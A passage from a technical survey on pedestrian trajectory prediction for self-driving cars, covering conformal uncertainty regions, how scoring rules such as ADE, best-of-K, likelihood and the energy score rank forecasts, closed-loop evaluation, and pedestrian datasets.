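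Using one score for the whole trajectory avoids the need for a union bound over time steps. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) divides the error at each step by a typical error for that step, computed from training data, and uses the largest ratio as the score. Suppose the typical errors at 1, 3 and 5 seconds are 0.3, 1.1 and 2.3 m, and a forecast is off by 0.2, 0.9 and 2.0 m. The ratios are 0.67, 0.82 and 0.87, so the score is 0.87. If the score at the conformal rank is 2.1, multiplying it by the typical errors gives radii of 0.6, 2.3 and 4.8 m, and the coverage guarantee applies to all three times together. A missing prediction counts as an infinite error, so a predictor cannot improve its score by dropping difficult cases.

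The regions can also be ellipses. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* rescales the covariance that its networks predict, using a separate conformal quantile of the recorded errors at each horizon. Forecasts with larger predicted covariance still get larger regions. For a Gaussian, the 90% ellipse extends to 2.15σ. If the conformal quantile is 3.1σ instead, every ellipse at that horizon becomes 1.44 times as wide.

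Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* that standard conformal guarantees typically fail between the sampled times. Their method covers the times in between using a bound on how irregular the motion can be, which they estimate from extra recordings at a higher frame rate.

### Covered on average, but who is missed?

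The 90% guarantee is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose nine in ten keep to the pavement and the circles contain 95% of them, while one in ten steps into the road and the circles contain only 45% of those. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds, even though the circles miss more than half of the pedestrians the car could hit.

Separate calibration for each situation reduces this problem. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, do this for vehicles in the nuPlan driving dataset, with different intervals for scenarios such as intersections and roundabouts. They measure errors along and across the road instead of in map coordinates, because braking late and drifting out of a lane produce different errors. Instead of using the union bound, they use a second part of the calibration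 data to fit a copula, a function that describes how errors at different time steps are related.

When the predictor outputs several paths, their score measures the error from the closest one, chosen separately for each direction and time step. The closest path isn't known in advance, so the guarantee protects a planner only if the car avoids the intervals around all the paths.

The same idea would suit pedestrians, with one group for people walking along the pavement and another for people approaching a kerb. But each group needs its own recordings, and there are fewest recordings of the rare situations that matter most.

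### When the car changes the pedestrian

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition, but it fails when a predictor is calibrated in Phoenix and used in a snowstorm in Boston. The car's own behaviour can also break the condition by changing how pedestrians move. Lindemann and colleagues assume that it does not, and say this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively.

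Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a circular dependency in which the conformal radius depends on how pedestrians behave, their behaviour depends on how the car drives, and how the car drives depends on the radius. They simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and a predictor that ignores this reaction. An ordinary conformal radius, calibrated without the interaction, was about 0.54 m. Almost none of the simulated pedestrians stayed within it for the whole 5 seconds, although the target was 90%.

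Recalibrating after every change of plan did not solve the problem at first, because each new radius described how people had reacted to the previous plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for the change itself. If κ is the most that the pedestrian's path can shift per metre of change in the radius, and q is the latest conformal radius, the new radius r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|,

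where r is the old radius. Starting from a cautious 2 m, with q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.2, the smallest solution is r′ = (0.8 + 0.2 × 2)/1.2 = 1.0 m. In their simulation the radius shrank over repeated episodes to about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

The method assumes that small changes in driving cause only small changes in walking. This assumption fits a pedestrian who edges away from a car, but not one who starts to cross because the car brakes slightly harder. The method must also start with a large radius that is already safe, and in this simulation each update used 1,000 runs with the same plan. A robotaxi company could collect such data only by changing its software slowly and recording many encounters with each version.

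*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) studies the same feedback and also recalibrates repeatedly. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, its method had a success rate up to 9.6% higher than other conformal methods.

### Adjusting the region while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction uses errors observed on the road instead of a fixed calibration set. A few seconds after each forecast, the car knows where the pedestrian went and can correct the radius q. The simplest rule is

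q ← q + η · (e − δ),

where e is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the correction. With δ = 10% and η = 0.5 m, a miss adds 0.45 m and a hit subtracts 0.05 m, so the radius settles where there is one miss for every nine hits. No exchangeability is needed, because the rule responds to whatever errors occur. The promise is weaker in return. It covers the long-run share of misses, not the next pedestrian.

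*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) brought adaptive regions to motion planning. The common version adjusts the target coverage instead of the radius. After a run of misses, the target can exceed 100%, which only an infinite region can satisfy. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) saw this repeatedly in simulated crowds. With that method, a robot moving against a flow of eight pedestrians took 102 seconds and timed out in every run.

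Their own method adjusts a separate radius for each horizon and adds a correction for accumulated past misses. The controller penalises paths that enter the regions but does not forbid them, so it always produces a path. A second check then tests whether that path stays clear of every region. If it does not, the robot tries a set of slower and turning manoeuvres, and brakes if none of them works. With this method the same robot took 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of runs. Across three kinds of crowd flow and up to 12 pedestrians, the success rate was always at least 80% and the collision rate at most 10%.

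Each setting had only ten runs, so a single collision changes the collision rate by ten percentage points. In a separate comparison with eight pedestrians moving in all directions, the full method collided in 20% of runs, compared with 10% for the same kind of crowd in the main table. The theorem behind the method bounds the share of time steps at which the robot comes too close to a pedestrian. The bound is the sum of the 10% target, the share of steps at which no safe action existed, the share at which the tracker had missed someone, and a term that shrinks very slowly. If the constant in that last term is 1, the term still adds 15 percentage points after an hour at ten updates a second.

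A long-run error rate is also a poor target for driving. A car can meet its 10% target by being right about hundreds of people on pavements and wrong about a group of children leaving school. The car sees each pedestrian for only a few seconds, so the rule learns mostly from other people. A radius that shrank on quiet streets is then too small when the car reaches the school.

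## Scoring probabilistic and deterministic forecasts on one scale

Coverage and Delta ESV cannot rank a single path against a distribution, because a single path has no region for the pedestrian to fall inside. Distance errors require a predicted position, so researchers must first reduce the distribution to one position or a short list of them. Much of the disagreement over which kind of forecast is better comes from how they make this reduction.

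The differences are easy to calculate for a hypothetical pedestrian who, in 3.6 seconds, will either still be at the kerb (0 m) or be 5 m into the road. The forecast "waits" predicts only 0 m, and the exact distribution gives each position its true probability.

### Average and final displacement error

For N pedestrians and T future steps, with predicted positions p̂ and recorded positions p,

ADE = (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ |p̂ᵢₜ − pᵢₜ|, FDE = (1/N) Σᵢ |p̂ᵢ_T − pᵢ_T|.

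Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) measure the distance between predicted and actual positions in metres, so they are easy to interpret. FDE uses only the last step, so a predicted path that wrongly crosses the car's lane but ends in the right place has an FDE of zero.

Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to wait or cross, and the two possible positions are 5 m apart. A single prediction between them, x metres from the waiting place, has an expected error of ½x + ½(5 − x), which is 2.5 m whatever x is. The halfway point scores as well as "waits", even though she will certainly not be there. When one outcome is more likely, the best single prediction is the likelier place. At a 10% chance of crossing, "waits" has an expected error of 0.50 m, the lowest of any single position. A predictor can therefore lower its ADE by ignoring what a minority of people do.

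In an extreme case, Kay, Bar and colleagues (2026, *MOVEBENCH*) found that the forecast with the lowest expected distance error in a benchmark of wild animals' movements was that the animal would not move.

ADE compares positions, so it cannot score a distribution directly. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that researchers quite commonly average the error over the whole distribution. Others score the mean position, and *Snapshot* (2024), a study of pedestrian predictors, scores only the most likely path. The table applies all three methods to the pedestrian with a 10% chance of crossing.

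| What ADE scores | Exact distribution (m) | "Waits" (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The mean position, 0.5 m from the kerb | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Every draw, then the average | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The most likely path | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On two of the three rows, a perfect forecast scores nearly twice as badly as one that rules out crossing. On the third, they tie because both forecasts have the same most likely path.

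The general result appears in Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*. The models there simulate how one driver follows another, but the proofs cover any forecast of a list of numbers. Let the forecast have mean μ and covariance Σ, and let the truth have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The expected squared error of the forecast's mean is

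|μ − μ₀|² + tr Σ₀,

where tr is the sum of the variances. Σ does not appear, so this score tests the mean and nothing else. A forecast that claims to be accurate to a centimetre and one that covers the whole street get the same score if their means agree. Averaging the squared error over draws gives

|μ − μ₀|² + tr Σ + tr Σ₀,

which is lowest when the forecast has no spread at all. A designer who trains or selects models on this average will therefore end up with overconfident ones, even if the pedestrians really do vary.

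Squared error favours forecasts near the average more strongly as the horizon grows. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proves for chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids that, far enough ahead, squared error favours forecasts close to the long-run average with almost no spread. The argument also applies to pedestrians, because it requires only that the future depends less on the present the further ahead one forecasts.

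### The closest of K paths

Best-of-K errors score only the closest of K predicted paths. minFDE measures the error at the last step, and minADE measures the average error over all steps. Definitions vary slightly. *LANet* (2025) describes the version used for Argoverse 2, a dataset of road users' movements, where the "best" path is the one with the closest endpoint. minADE is then that path's average error, even if another path has a lower average.

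*Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that researchers adopted these variants to compare models that output one path with models that output several. The comparison is unfair to the single-path model. Suppose a pedestrian's final position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction, and two predictors both have this distribution exactly right. One outputs the mean and is off by 1.25 m on average. The other outputs 20 random draws, each off by 1.77 m on average, but the closest is off by only about 0.5 m. Since both predictors have the same information, the 60% gap between their scores comes entirely from the 19 extra attempts.

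The score also doesn't penalise errors in the other 19 paths, so spreading the paths out is an easy way to improve it. Suppose a forecast gives the pedestrian at the kerb an equal chance of being anywhere from 10 m behind it to 15 m in front. This forecast is useless to a car, but the closest of 20 draws from it is about 0.6 m from the truth on average. If crossing and waiting are equally likely, any single path between the two places is off by 2.5 m on average.

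Best-of-20 error can favor a wrong distribution over the right one. Suppose a pedestrian has a 10% chance of crossing. When a predictor draws 20 paths from the exact distribution, there is a 12% chance that all of them show her waiting. If she then crosses, the error is 5 m, so the expected best-of-20 error is 0.1 × 0.12 × 5, or 0.06 m. A predictor that claims a 50% chance of crossing almost always includes a crossing path among its 20, so its expected error is practically zero, although its stated probability is five times too high. *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score* (Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull, 2024) shows formally that best-of-K is not a strictly proper scoring rule. The expected value of a strictly proper score is best only for the true distribution.

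Zhou and colleagues add that the number of attempts changes which forecast wins. With one attempt, the best forecast has no spread. For a Gaussian truth with standard deviation σ₀ in D dimensions, the spread that minimises the squared best-of-K error approaches

σ₀ √(1 + 2/D)

as the number of attempts becomes very large. For one position on the ground, D is 2, and the winning forecast is 41% too wide. For a path of twelve steps, D is 24 and the excess is only 4%. But with a realistic number of attempts the winner is nowhere near this limit. In tests with 1,200-step trajectories, the winning spread had shifted by more than 130% by the time the number of attempts reached 2,000. A ranking at K = 20 may therefore differ from one at K = 6 for reasons unrelated to pedestrians.

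*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, describes two fixes. The first plots minADE against K and reports the area under the curve, which removes the arbitrary choice of K but still counts only the closest path. The second, the average Mahalanobis distance (AMD), measures the error in units of the forecast's own spread. Doubling a forecast's spread can halve its AMD, so *Social-Implicit* (2022) also reports AMV, which measures the size of the spread. The two metrics together describe a forecast better than one alone, but they don't rank two predictors when one has the better AMD and the other the better AMV.

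For joint forecasts of several road users, Mészáros found that neither best-of-K errors nor the error of the most likely forecast shows whether a model has lost a mode. She instead sorts futures by how the paths pass each other, for example by who goes first, and checks whether the model's forecasts include the passing order that occurred.

### Miss rate and Brier-weighted error

The miss rate counts a predicted endpoint as close enough if it lands inside a window around the true one. The window is a circle of radius 2 m on Argoverse 2 and a rectangle whose size depends on the road user's speed on Waymo's benchmark. On Argoverse 2, an endpoint 0.1 m from the true one counts the same as one 1.9 m away, so a model can lower its miss rate by spacing its endpoints out until their windows barely overlap.

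A 2 m threshold is generous for pedestrians. In the example used to introduce distributions, the woman either stops at the kerb or is 1.5 m into the road. Both positions are within 2 m of the kerb, so a predictor that always predicts that she stops there would have a miss rate of zero.

Unlike these two scores, Brier-weighted FDE uses the probabilities that a predictor attaches to its paths. *LMR* (2023) defines it as the closest path's final error plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the predictor gave that path. This penalizes a predictor that lists six paths without indicating which are likely. But the sum mixes metres with squared probabilities, so even giving the closest path a probability of zero raises the score only as much as one extra metre of error.

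It also has a flaw that matters for rare behaviour. The full Brier score, a proper rule for probabilities, also adds the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not happen. The version used for trajectories leaves these out. With two possible outcomes the best strategy is still honesty, but with three it is not. Suppose a man will walk on along the pavement with probability 60%, stop with probability 30% and cross with probability 10%, and a predictor has one exact path for each. Honest probabilities give an expected penalty of

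0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.324.

Stating 67%, 33% and 0% instead gives 0.300, which is the lowest possible. The winning forecast is the one that denies he will cross.

### One model, two sets of answers

Distance errors and window scores favour different sets of paths. Bunching several paths around the most likely endpoint improves minFDE, because one of them will be very close to the true endpoint, but the extra paths don't help window scores. Waymo's main measure, soft mAP, is a window score that also uses confidences. It counts the most confident endpoint inside each window as correct, counts endpoints outside as errors, and ignores any others inside. It then ranks all predictions in the dataset by the confidence the predictor gave them and summarises how well the ranking separates correct predictions from errors.

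Designers have responded by tailoring their models to the metric. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes models for Argoverse 2 trained on the distance between the true path and the closest predicted path, and models for Waymo that output 64 paths and then remove near-duplicates. Some groups train a separate model for each metric. Knoche and colleagues instead train one model on negative log-likelihood (NLL) and choose the six submitted paths afterwards.

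For minFDE, the program draws many endpoints from the predicted distribution and adjusts six points to minimize the average distance from each draw to its nearest point. For window scores, it picks the endpoint that falls inside the windows of the most draws, removes those draws, and repeats until it has six. Each pick's confidence is the share of draws it accounts for.

The table gives results on Waymo's test set for one trained model with each choice of outputs. The last row gives the best earlier result in each column, and these results come from three different models.

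| Outputs chosen for | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window scores | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 |
| Distance | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 |
| Best earlier model | 0.480 | 10.8% | 1.05 |

Choosing different outputs from the same distribution changed soft mAP threefold, while the earlier leaders' scores differ by a few hundredths. Someone who saw only the first two rows might think they came from a strong model and a weak one.

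The choice of output paths can also change which training method scores better. When each model submitted its six paths directly, training on the closest path gave a minFDE of 1.05 m, against 1.22 m for NLL training. When the program chose the paths to minimise distance error, NLL training did better, with 1.02 m against 1.08 m. The closest-path model got worse because the optimised points are good only if the predicted distribution is right. For one version of another predictor, QCNet, minFDE more than doubled, from 1.34 to 2.96 m. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to QCNet aligning its uncertainty with the road user's last observed heading, which is wrong on a curve.

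The results come from one dataset and combine all types of road users. The training method tended to overfit in preliminary tests on Argoverse 2. The selection step uses only endpoints and takes too much computation to run in a car, though it is meant only for scoring.

A distribution can be compared fairly with a single path on ADE in the same way, by scoring the one position that minimises the distribution's expected error. At the kerb, with a 10% chance of crossing, that is the position where the pedestrian waits, so the two forecasts tie at 0.50 m. The distribution is the better forecast and no longer scores worse, but ADE still can't show its advantage.

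### Likelihood from samples

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the predicted distribution itself and is strictly proper, but it requires a density. A single path has no density, and many generative predictors output only samples. Evaluators therefore estimate a density with kernel density estimation, here by placing a Gaussian kernel of width h on each of the N samples.

The score then depends on the kernel bandwidth h as well as on the predictor. One common rule sets h to the samples' overall standard deviation times N^(−1/5). Suppose the pedestrian is equally likely to wait or cross, and her position varies around each place with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The exact distribution has an average NLL of 0.50. Twenty samples drawn from it have an overall standard deviation of 2.5 m, so the rule sets h to 1.4 m, seven times the true width of each mode. This smoothing raises the perfect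 predictor's score to about 1.95, which removes most of its advantage over a single Gaussian stretched over both places, a poor forecast that scores 2.34.

Mészáros criticizes the standard method for this strong tendency to over-smooth and proposes ROME. ROME sorts the samples into clusters, rescales each cluster, fits bumps within it, and adds up the results. In the example, each cluster would get a width suited to 0.2 m of scatter.

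NLL is exploitable too, because a probability density has no upper limit. Suppose a fifth of the recorded pedestrians stand still and the dataset repeats their coordinates exactly. A predictor that normally uses a standard deviation of 0.2 m can move 1% of its probability into a spike 1 mm wide at the present position. This improves the NLL for each standing pedestrian by about 6 per step and worsens it for everyone else by 0.01. The average improves by 1.2, although the forecasts give the car no new information about pedestrians who move.

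*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* points out that log-likelihood values are also hard to interpret. They change with the unit of length, so results in pixels can't be compared directly with results in metres. One forecast that gives almost no density to the path the pedestrian took can outweigh thousands of good ones. Evaluators can cap the penalty, but the cap affects the ranking.

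### The energy score

The energy score avoids densities and still covers both kinds of forecast. For a forecast distribution and an observed position y, it is

ES = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and lower is better. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the truth. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which compensates a forecast for its spread. It is strictly proper, so the compensation is exactly enough to make the true distribution the best one to state.

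If the forecast is a single position x̂, every draw equals x̂. The first term of the energy score becomes |x̂ − y| and the second becomes zero, so the score is the distance error. Averaged over the forecast steps, the score equals the path's ADE in metres, so probabilistic and single-path forecasts can be compared on the same scale.

When crossing and waiting are equally likely, a draw from the exact distribution is 5 m off half the time, so E|X − y| is 2.5 m. Two draws also differ half the time, so E|X − X′| is 2.5 m as well, and the score is 2.5 − 2.5/2 = 1.25 m. For the uniform spread from −10 to 15 m, the average distance from a draw to either place is 6.5 m and the average distance between two draws is 8.33 m, so the score is 6.5 − 8.33/2 = 2.33 m.

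The table compares five forecasts on three scores, for an even chance of crossing and for a 10% chance. All values are in metres.

| Forecast | Even chance: ADE of the mean | Best of 20 | Energy score | 10% chance: ADE of the mean | Best of 20 | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Waits" | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halfway point | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
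| 50% crosses | 2.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 10% crosses | 2.50 | 0.30 | 2.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Uniform, −10 to 15 m | 2.50 | 0.60 | 2.33 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 2.33 |

Only the energy score ranks the right forecast first in both cases. The ADE of the mean is the same for all five forecasts at an even chance of crossing, and best-of-20 ranks "50% crosses" first regardless of the true probability. At an even chance, the uniform spread has a slightly better energy score than "waits" (2.33 against 2.50, where lower is better) because "waits" puts all its probability on one path, which is 5 m off half the time.

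For the pedestrian whose position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, the mean alone scores 1.25 and the exact distribution scores 0.89. Stating the uncertainty therefore improves the score by 29%, about half the inflated 60% gain measured with best-of-20.

### Estimating the score from draws

With N draws x₁ to x_N, Zhou and colleagues use the estimate

(1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − [1 / (2N(N − 1))] Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, summed over all i ≠ j.

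Dividing by 2N(N − 1) makes the estimate equal the true energy score on average for any N of two or more, so extra draws reduce the noise without changing which forecast scores best on average. Dividing by 2N² instead adds E|X − X′|/(2N) to the average score. With six draws and a 10% chance of crossing, this adds 0.075 m, so the exact distribution averages 0.525 m, which is worse than the 0.50 m for the single-path forecast "waits". If a predictor outputs six paths with stated probabilities, however, those six are the whole forecast, and the evaluator should weight every pair by its probabilities without any correction.

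An evaluator must also choose between scoring each step separately and scoring the whole path as one list of 24 coordinates. For a single-path forecast, only the first method gives the average displacement error (ADE). If the path is off by 1 m at all twelve steps, its ADE is 1 m, but its score as a list is √12 m, or about 3.5 m. However, scoring each step separately ignores how positions at different steps are related, so a predictor whose sampled paths jump between the kerb and the road at every step can get the same score as one whose sampled paths either wait or cross.

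Even when the energy score is applied to the whole path, it may only weakly penalize unrealistic movement. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports earlier criticism that the score is not very sensitive to errors in the dependence between quantities. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the variogram score, which compares the recorded change in position between two moments with the expected change under the forecast. For the jumping draws, the forecast would imply a typical change of metres within 0.4 seconds, while the recorded change would be half a metre. The variogram score is not strictly proper for a whole distribution, so it can only supplement the energy score.

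### Proper in theory, weak on small samples

A strictly proper score favors the correct forecast on average, given unlimited data. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested how well scores detect faulty forecasts from 30 observations. They built 19 kinds of faulty forecast from known distributions and made each fault just large enough for NLL to detect it 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. They then tested the other scores on the same faults.

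The energy score detected a shifted mean nearly as often as NLL did, but it detected missing correlations only about a quarter of the time. A missing mode is the fault that matters most at a kerb. The energy score detected a missing mode about 10% of the time and an extra mode 13% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. No other score that works without the exact density was better at detecting missing or extra modes.

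The power to detect a shifted mean also depended on the number of draws, and it fell below 20% when there were fewer draws than forecast quantities. Pedestrian forecasts customarily use only 20 draws for a path with 24 coordinates.

This is less alarming for pedestrian benchmarks because they have thousands of test cases instead of 30, and because the fault sizes were chosen to be hard to detect. But a benchmark may have only a few dozen examples of the situation in which a mode is missing. Marcotte and colleagues recommend more observations, more draws, and separate checks of calibration and sharpness.

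### The pedestrian who rarely crosses

The energy score has a weakness that no amount of data removes. If the true chance of crossing is p and the forecast says q, the expected score in the kerb example is

5 × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The first term is the penalty for being wrong, and the second is unavoidable. A forecast that rules out crossing (q = 0) incurs a penalty of only 5p². The last column gives the number of such pedestrians an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting that penalty at a 5% false-alarm rate.

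| True chance of crossing | "Waits" (m) | Exact distribution (m) | Difference (m) | Pedestrians needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 220 |
| 2% | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 1,200 |

In the lower two rows, the evaluator needs 22 to 24 people who step out, however many others wait. Also, if one pedestrian in 50 in a benchmark is at such a kerb and the rest are walking along pavements, the 0.05 m difference shrinks to 0.001 m in the overall average, and a slightly better estimate of walking speed would outweigh it.

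The two forecasts have very different consequences for the car. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 for a collision and 1 for braking, and a 10% chance of crossing, a planner that trusts "waits" incurs an average penalty of 100, while one that trusts the exact distribution incurs 1. Scoring a forecast by the penalty from the decision it leads to would reflect this difference, and such a score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because every stated chance above 0.1% leads the planner to brake and so gets the same score. The score also depends on the penalties and on the planner.

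### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, wanted a score that allows for the consequences of an error without tying it to one planner. Their method keeps ADE, FDE or any other error and multiplies it by a weight for each road user. It has three steps:

1. Write down a cost for the car's motion that adds up terms such as distance from the lane centre, control effort and closeness to other road users, and find the weights of the terms that best explain how human drivers drove.
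2. Calculate how much this cost changes when a predicted position moves slightly. This is the plan's sensitivity to that road user.
3. Give errors a larger weight where the sensitivity is high.

In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts had identical errors, an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15, but one veered into the car's path and the other steered away from it. The first had a sensitivity of 0.90 and the second 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the path actually taken. Each forecast's weight was 1 plus any excess over the true path's sensitivity, which gives 1.33 for the first and 1 for the second. The weighted error was therefore 25% lower for the forecast that steered away.

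The method was also applied to nuScenes driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Minimising the learned cost reproduced the human driver's path with a maximum error that averaged 0.6 to 0.7 m, so the cost is a reasonable stand-in for a planner. Trajectron++ predicted pedestrians with large and small influence on the car about equally well, but did worse on those with moderate influence. Distance alone was a poor guide to influence, because the nearest people were often on pavements.

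The weighting in the head-on example has a serious gap. It gives extra weight only to false alarms, which are forecasts that make a road user look more important than they really are. A forecast that wrongly places a person outside the car's path gets a weight of 1. At the kerb, "waits" would have a low sensitivity and so get no extra penalty when the pedestrian crosses. Using the sensitivity of the recorded path as the weight would fix this but would ignore false alarms, so a safety score would need both weights.

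### Scoring the crossing itself

A simpler approach is to score a yes-or-no prediction instead of positions, such as whether the pedestrian will enter the car's path within three seconds. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* examines whether the usual position metrics measure what an application needs, and for a braking decision they often don't. A yes-or-no score counts a half-metre error across a kerb but ignores one along a pavement.

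The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, can compare a distribution with a single path, because a single path gives the event a probability of 0 or 1. But in the kerb example the energy score equals the Brier score times 5 m, so the relative difference between "waits" and the exact distribution is as small as before. The logarithmic score, minus the log of the probability given to the actual outcome, is much more sensitive to such differences. If the true chance is 10% and the forecast is 1%, the expected Brier score worsens by 9% and the logarithmic score by 44%. A single path that predicts "waits" gets an infinite penalty the first time someone crosses. This is harsh but not unreasonable if a planner would take the forecast literally.

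Reporting missed crossings and false alarms separately is often clearer. Suppose 1,000 people stand near kerbs and 20 step out. A predictor that always predicts "waits" is right 98% of the time. Another flags 60 people, 15 of whom step out, and is right 95% of the time. With the costs above, the first leads to 20 collisions and a cost of 20,000, and the second to 5 collisions and 60 slowdowns, a cost of 5,060. Scores based only on ranking, such as the area under the curve of hits against false alarms, do not detect wrongly scaled probabilities. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, but a planner with a fixed threshold would no longer brake for most of these people.

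### Driving on the forecast

All of these scores compare forecasts with recordings, in which people move the same way whatever the car does. A closed-loop test lets a planner drive on the forecasts in simulation and scores the drive by collisions, progress and comfort. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. A car that drives itself gets into situations that the recorded driver never met. Scoring against a recording penalises valid alternatives to what was recorded. Other road users in a recording can't react to the car being tested. Tests on recordings also leave out the controller and the simulator's dynamics.

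Distance errors can be a poor guide to driving outcomes. In simulated drives with a planner called VaVAM, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (median distance 1.2 m) than plans from completed drives (2.0 m). The undesirable behaviour was concentrated in the middle of the planned path, which FDE does not measure. These errors are in the car's own path rather than a pedestrian's, but the distance measure is the same.

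For forecasts of other road users, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance arises mainly because the planner's behaviour changes the scene the predictor has to forecast. When the study measured average displacement error (ADE) inside the interactive simulation, the resulting score, called Dynamic ADE, correlated significantly with driving performance. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) uses a similar name for a weaker test. It recalculates the error as each new observation arrives and averages the results, which tests the predictor under realistic timing but does not let the pedestrians respond to the vehicle.

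Scores that take less effort than simulation may partly replace it. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for planners tested both on recordings and in simulation. ADE and FDE have shown no reliable correlation with closed-loop driving scores, but ranking the planners by the product of three safety-aware scores from recordings gave almost the same order as the simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Only eight methods had complete data, so the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.98.

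Closed-loop tests that count collisions need many runs, even with better simulators, because collisions are rare. If one forecast leads to a collision in 1% of runs and another in 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 runs with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result then holds only for the planner and simulated pedestrians used in the test. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports the collision rate and the distance error at every half-second up to 6 seconds, which shows when a drive begins to go wrong as well as how it ends.

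## Datasets and test protocols

Researchers test a predictor by splitting each recording of a pedestrian in two. They give the predictor the first part, called the observation window, and score its forecast against the second. The dataset determines which situations the test covers, while the protocol determines how much of the test material also appeared in training and whether the input tracks are clean or contain a real tracker's errors.

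### Pedestrians filmed from above

Fixed cameras made the ETH and UCY recordings in Switzerland and Cyprus, at places such as a university entrance, a hotel and a shopping street. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) counts 749 tracks in ETH and 909 in UCY, with 2.5 positions per second. Researchers divide the recordings into five scenes, ETH, HOTEL, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2, which together last under 40 minutes. The usual test gives the predictor 8 positions (3.2 seconds) and scores its forecast of the next 12 (4.8 seconds). These scenes are good for testing how people walk around one another, and nearly every pedestrian predictor has a published score on them. But they contain almost no traffic, so they don't show pedestrians deciding whether to step in front of a car.

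The Stanford Drone Dataset is larger, with 10,240 tracks from eight places on a university campus. Pedestrians, cyclists and skateboarders make up 94.5% of the tracks, and most of the cars are parked.

Bock and colleagues built the inD dataset from ten hours of drone video of four intersections in Aachen, Germany. The intersections have no traffic lights and a 50 km/h limit, so the video shows pedestrians choosing when to cross among moving cars. The drone flew at up to 100 m, where road users rarely notice it and parked vans do not hide people from it. The dataset is limited to one city and to good light and low wind.

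### Pedestrians seen from a vehicle

JAAD and PIE are dashboard-camera videos with a box drawn around each pedestrian and a label for whether the person crosses. Researchers can use them to test cues that an overhead view hides, such as pose and gaze. In the usual test, a model observes a pedestrian for 0.5 seconds and forecasts the next 1.5 seconds, in pixels. According to the braking table in the first section, 1.5 seconds is just enough for an emergency stop from 50 km/h and too short for a gentle one. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) notes that the car in PIE is often stationary, which makes forecasting easier. The paper's dataset, IDD-PeD, has 5,000 pedestrians filmed from cars in dense Indian traffic, by day and night, at a median speed of 30 km/h.

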